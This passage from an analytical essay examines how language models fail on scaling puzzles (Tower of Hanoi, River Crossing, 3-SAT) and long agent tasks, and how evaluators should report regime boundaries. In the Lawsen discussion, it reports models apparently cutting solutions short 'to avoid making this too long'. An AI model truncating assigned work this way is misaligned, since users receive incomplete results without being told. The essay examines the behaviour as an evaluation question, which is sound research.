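A single law can explain both the medium and large ranges. If reasoning only shifts a smooth success curve towards larger puzzles, there will be a range where only the reasoning model succeeds, followed by one where neither does. In Tower of Hanoi, plotting success against the number of disks makes the drop look even more sudden, because a puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N - 1 moves. The table shows what would happen to a model with a constant 0.2% chance of error per move.

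| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so a constant hazard produces an apparent cliff when the horizontal axis shows disks.

A constant error rate doesn't easily explain two other findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first error occurs, although a few examples could differ by chance. The reasoning models also used more tokens as puzzles grew, then fewer near the size where they began to fail completely, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. This change in effort is better evidence of a new cause of failure than the drop in accuracy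 is.

The number of moves also doesn't determine success across puzzles. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the experimental design caused the apparent reasoning failures. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution when the boat holds three people, yet the test counted every such attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also identifies the unsolvable puzzles as a flaw.

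Lawsen's other main objection is about answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for only about 12 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models started failing before nine disks, when a full solution would still fit well within the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing outputs that cut the list short "to avoid making this too long". That would explain why token use fell even if the models understood the puzzle.

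When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though the test included too few attempts for firm conclusions. Writing a well-known program is also a different task from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues had already given models the algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The two results suggest that the models knew a method but could not, or did not, carry out every step.

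Shojaee and colleagues replied by restricting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and pointing to Checker Jumping. This answers part of the criticism. The impossible puzzles invalidate the results at the largest River Crossing sizes but not the earlier drop, since failures had already occurred at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable. The output limit can't explain the failures on Checker Jumping, because 20 checkers need only 120 moves.

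Later experiments suggest that the position of the drop depends heavily on the model and on how it produces its answer. In the letter-replacement test by Hou and colleagues, GPT-5's characteristic length was ten times that of Claude 4 Sonnet. In the million-step system that divides Tower of Hanoi among many agents, the error rate stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. A drop in a single long reply therefore poorly predicts how the same kind of model will perform when the harness gives it one step at a time.

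### Language models on 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT lets evaluators compare a model's failures with a threshold in the problem itself. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) divides formulas into an easy region with few clauses per variable, a hard region around 4.267 clauses per variable, and another easy region above that. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows this pattern for a conventional solver on formulas with 75 variables, where the number of decisions the solver has to make peaks near the threshold and then falls.

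A language model that searches for a solution might therefore do worst near the threshold and improve beyond it. If longer formulas simply caused more errors, its accuracy would keep falling as clauses were added.

But a dip in accuracy near the threshold could also come from a shortcut. Suppose a model only counts clauses, answering "satisfiable" below the threshold and "unsatisfiable" above it. It would almost always be right far from the threshold and right half the time at it. With 100 variables, its accuracy would be below 65% only within a band about 17 clauses wide, centred near 429 clauses. As the number of variables grew, this dip would narrow along with the transition itself, even though the model used the same shortcut throughout.

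To rule this out, an evaluator needs formulas for which the clause count suggests the wrong answer. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* includes unsatisfiable formulas with few clauses per variable and tracks how often models classify them correctly as the number of variables grows. It tests OpenAI's o1 on formulas with up to 140 variables. A model can't classify these unsatisfiable formulas correctly by counting clauses, so the results on them are better evidence of whether accuracy depends on size.

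One ratio isn't always enough to locate the threshold. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a set of ordinary sentences can all be true at once. For some kinds of sentence, the ratio of sentences to words of one type locates the threshold, where about half the sets are satisfiable. When the sentences also contain transitive verbs, the ratio of sentences to verbs matters too. The threshold is then a line on a plot of two governing parameters, as in GraphNav.

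### Breakdown in long tasks

*Beyond pass@1* tries to detect when an agent stops making coherent progress, which the paper calls a meltdown. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks take people up to five minutes and the longest take at least two hours.

The detector uses entropy to measure the variety of tools in an agent's last five calls. Entropy is zero if all five calls use the same tool and 2.3 bits if each uses a different one. The detector reports a meltdown when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen since the previous window. Five calls spread over three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, and five calls spread over four tools have 1.92, so the detector responds whenever an agent starts using four different tools within five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it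 and runs a test could trigger the detector while working normally. The detector would miss an agent that repeats the same call forever, although the paper gives such loops as an example of a meltdown.

This makes the paper's main result about meltdowns difficult to interpret. On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% of any other model's. These two models were among the most successful. The paper attributes their high rates to ambitious strategies that sometimes go wrong, but the models may just use a wider variety of tools. As tasks got longer, DeepSeek's rate rose from 4% to 10%, fell to 5%, then rose to 19%, which gives no clear boundary.

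The paper's claim that success falls faster than independent errors would predict depends on how one measures task length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22% of the long ones. If the long tasks are four times as long, as the paper assumes, independent errors predict a 33% success rate on them. But measured by how long they take a human, the long tasks are at least six times as long, which predicts 19% or less. For DeepSeek V3, a constant error rate per minute predicts at most 17% on the longest tasks, but the model completed about 80%.

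The time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its length for these agents. The average score for partly completed software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person about an hour may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of similar length may need 15 to 25. A boundary measured in tool calls might therefore apply to both domains, even if one measured in minutes would not.

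Some failures on long tasks also happen too early to come from a long series of mistakes. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first subtask 1% of the time on short tasks and 25% of the time on the longest. The paper interprets this as evidence that errors lead to more errors, but the increase could equally mean that longer tasks have harder first subtasks.

### What a map of regimes should report

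Someone using a map of regimes needs to know where the boundaries are, how certain their locations are, and which governing parameters predict success on each side. The rule for placing a boundary should not depend on how closely the tests are spaced. An evaluator could report the size at which success falls to 50% and the range of sizes over which it falls from 80% to 20%. Repeating the measurement with closer spacing would show whether the drop is spread over a range of sizes, and repeating it for larger systems would show whether that range narrows.

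The uncertainty estimate must account for runs that tend to succeed or fail together. If a curve has a midpoint of 14 and a slope of 10, making 100 independent runs at the midpoint would locate it with a standard error of about 0.3. Boundaries at 14.0 and 15.6, like those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, would then clearly differ. But each setting in Song and Cai's main grid used ten variants of each of ten task templates. If similarities within templates made 100 runs as informative as 20 independent ones, the standard error would be about 0.6 and the difference could be due to chance. Answering ten problems in one reply caused a loss of about this size in some of Hou and colleagues' tests.

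Evaluators should also report the conditions under which they measured a boundary, including the harness, the step limit and the output limit. An agent's boundary may move when its harness preserves more of its notes, much as the onset of turbulence depends on how still the water was beforehand. If changing one of these conditions moves the boundary, the map needs an axis for that condition or a separate line for each of its values.

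An evaluator who calls the two sides of a boundary different regimes should fit a law on one side and show that its predictions fail on the other by more than their uncertainty. The map should then name the parameters that work on each side, since some matter on only one, as roughness does in pipes. For an agent, the number of steps might predict success while its record of the world is accurate, and state size might matter more once the record becomes unreliable. Giving the agent the true state would test this, because it should help much more in the second regime. If there are too few runs to locate the boundary, the map should show a band instead of a line.
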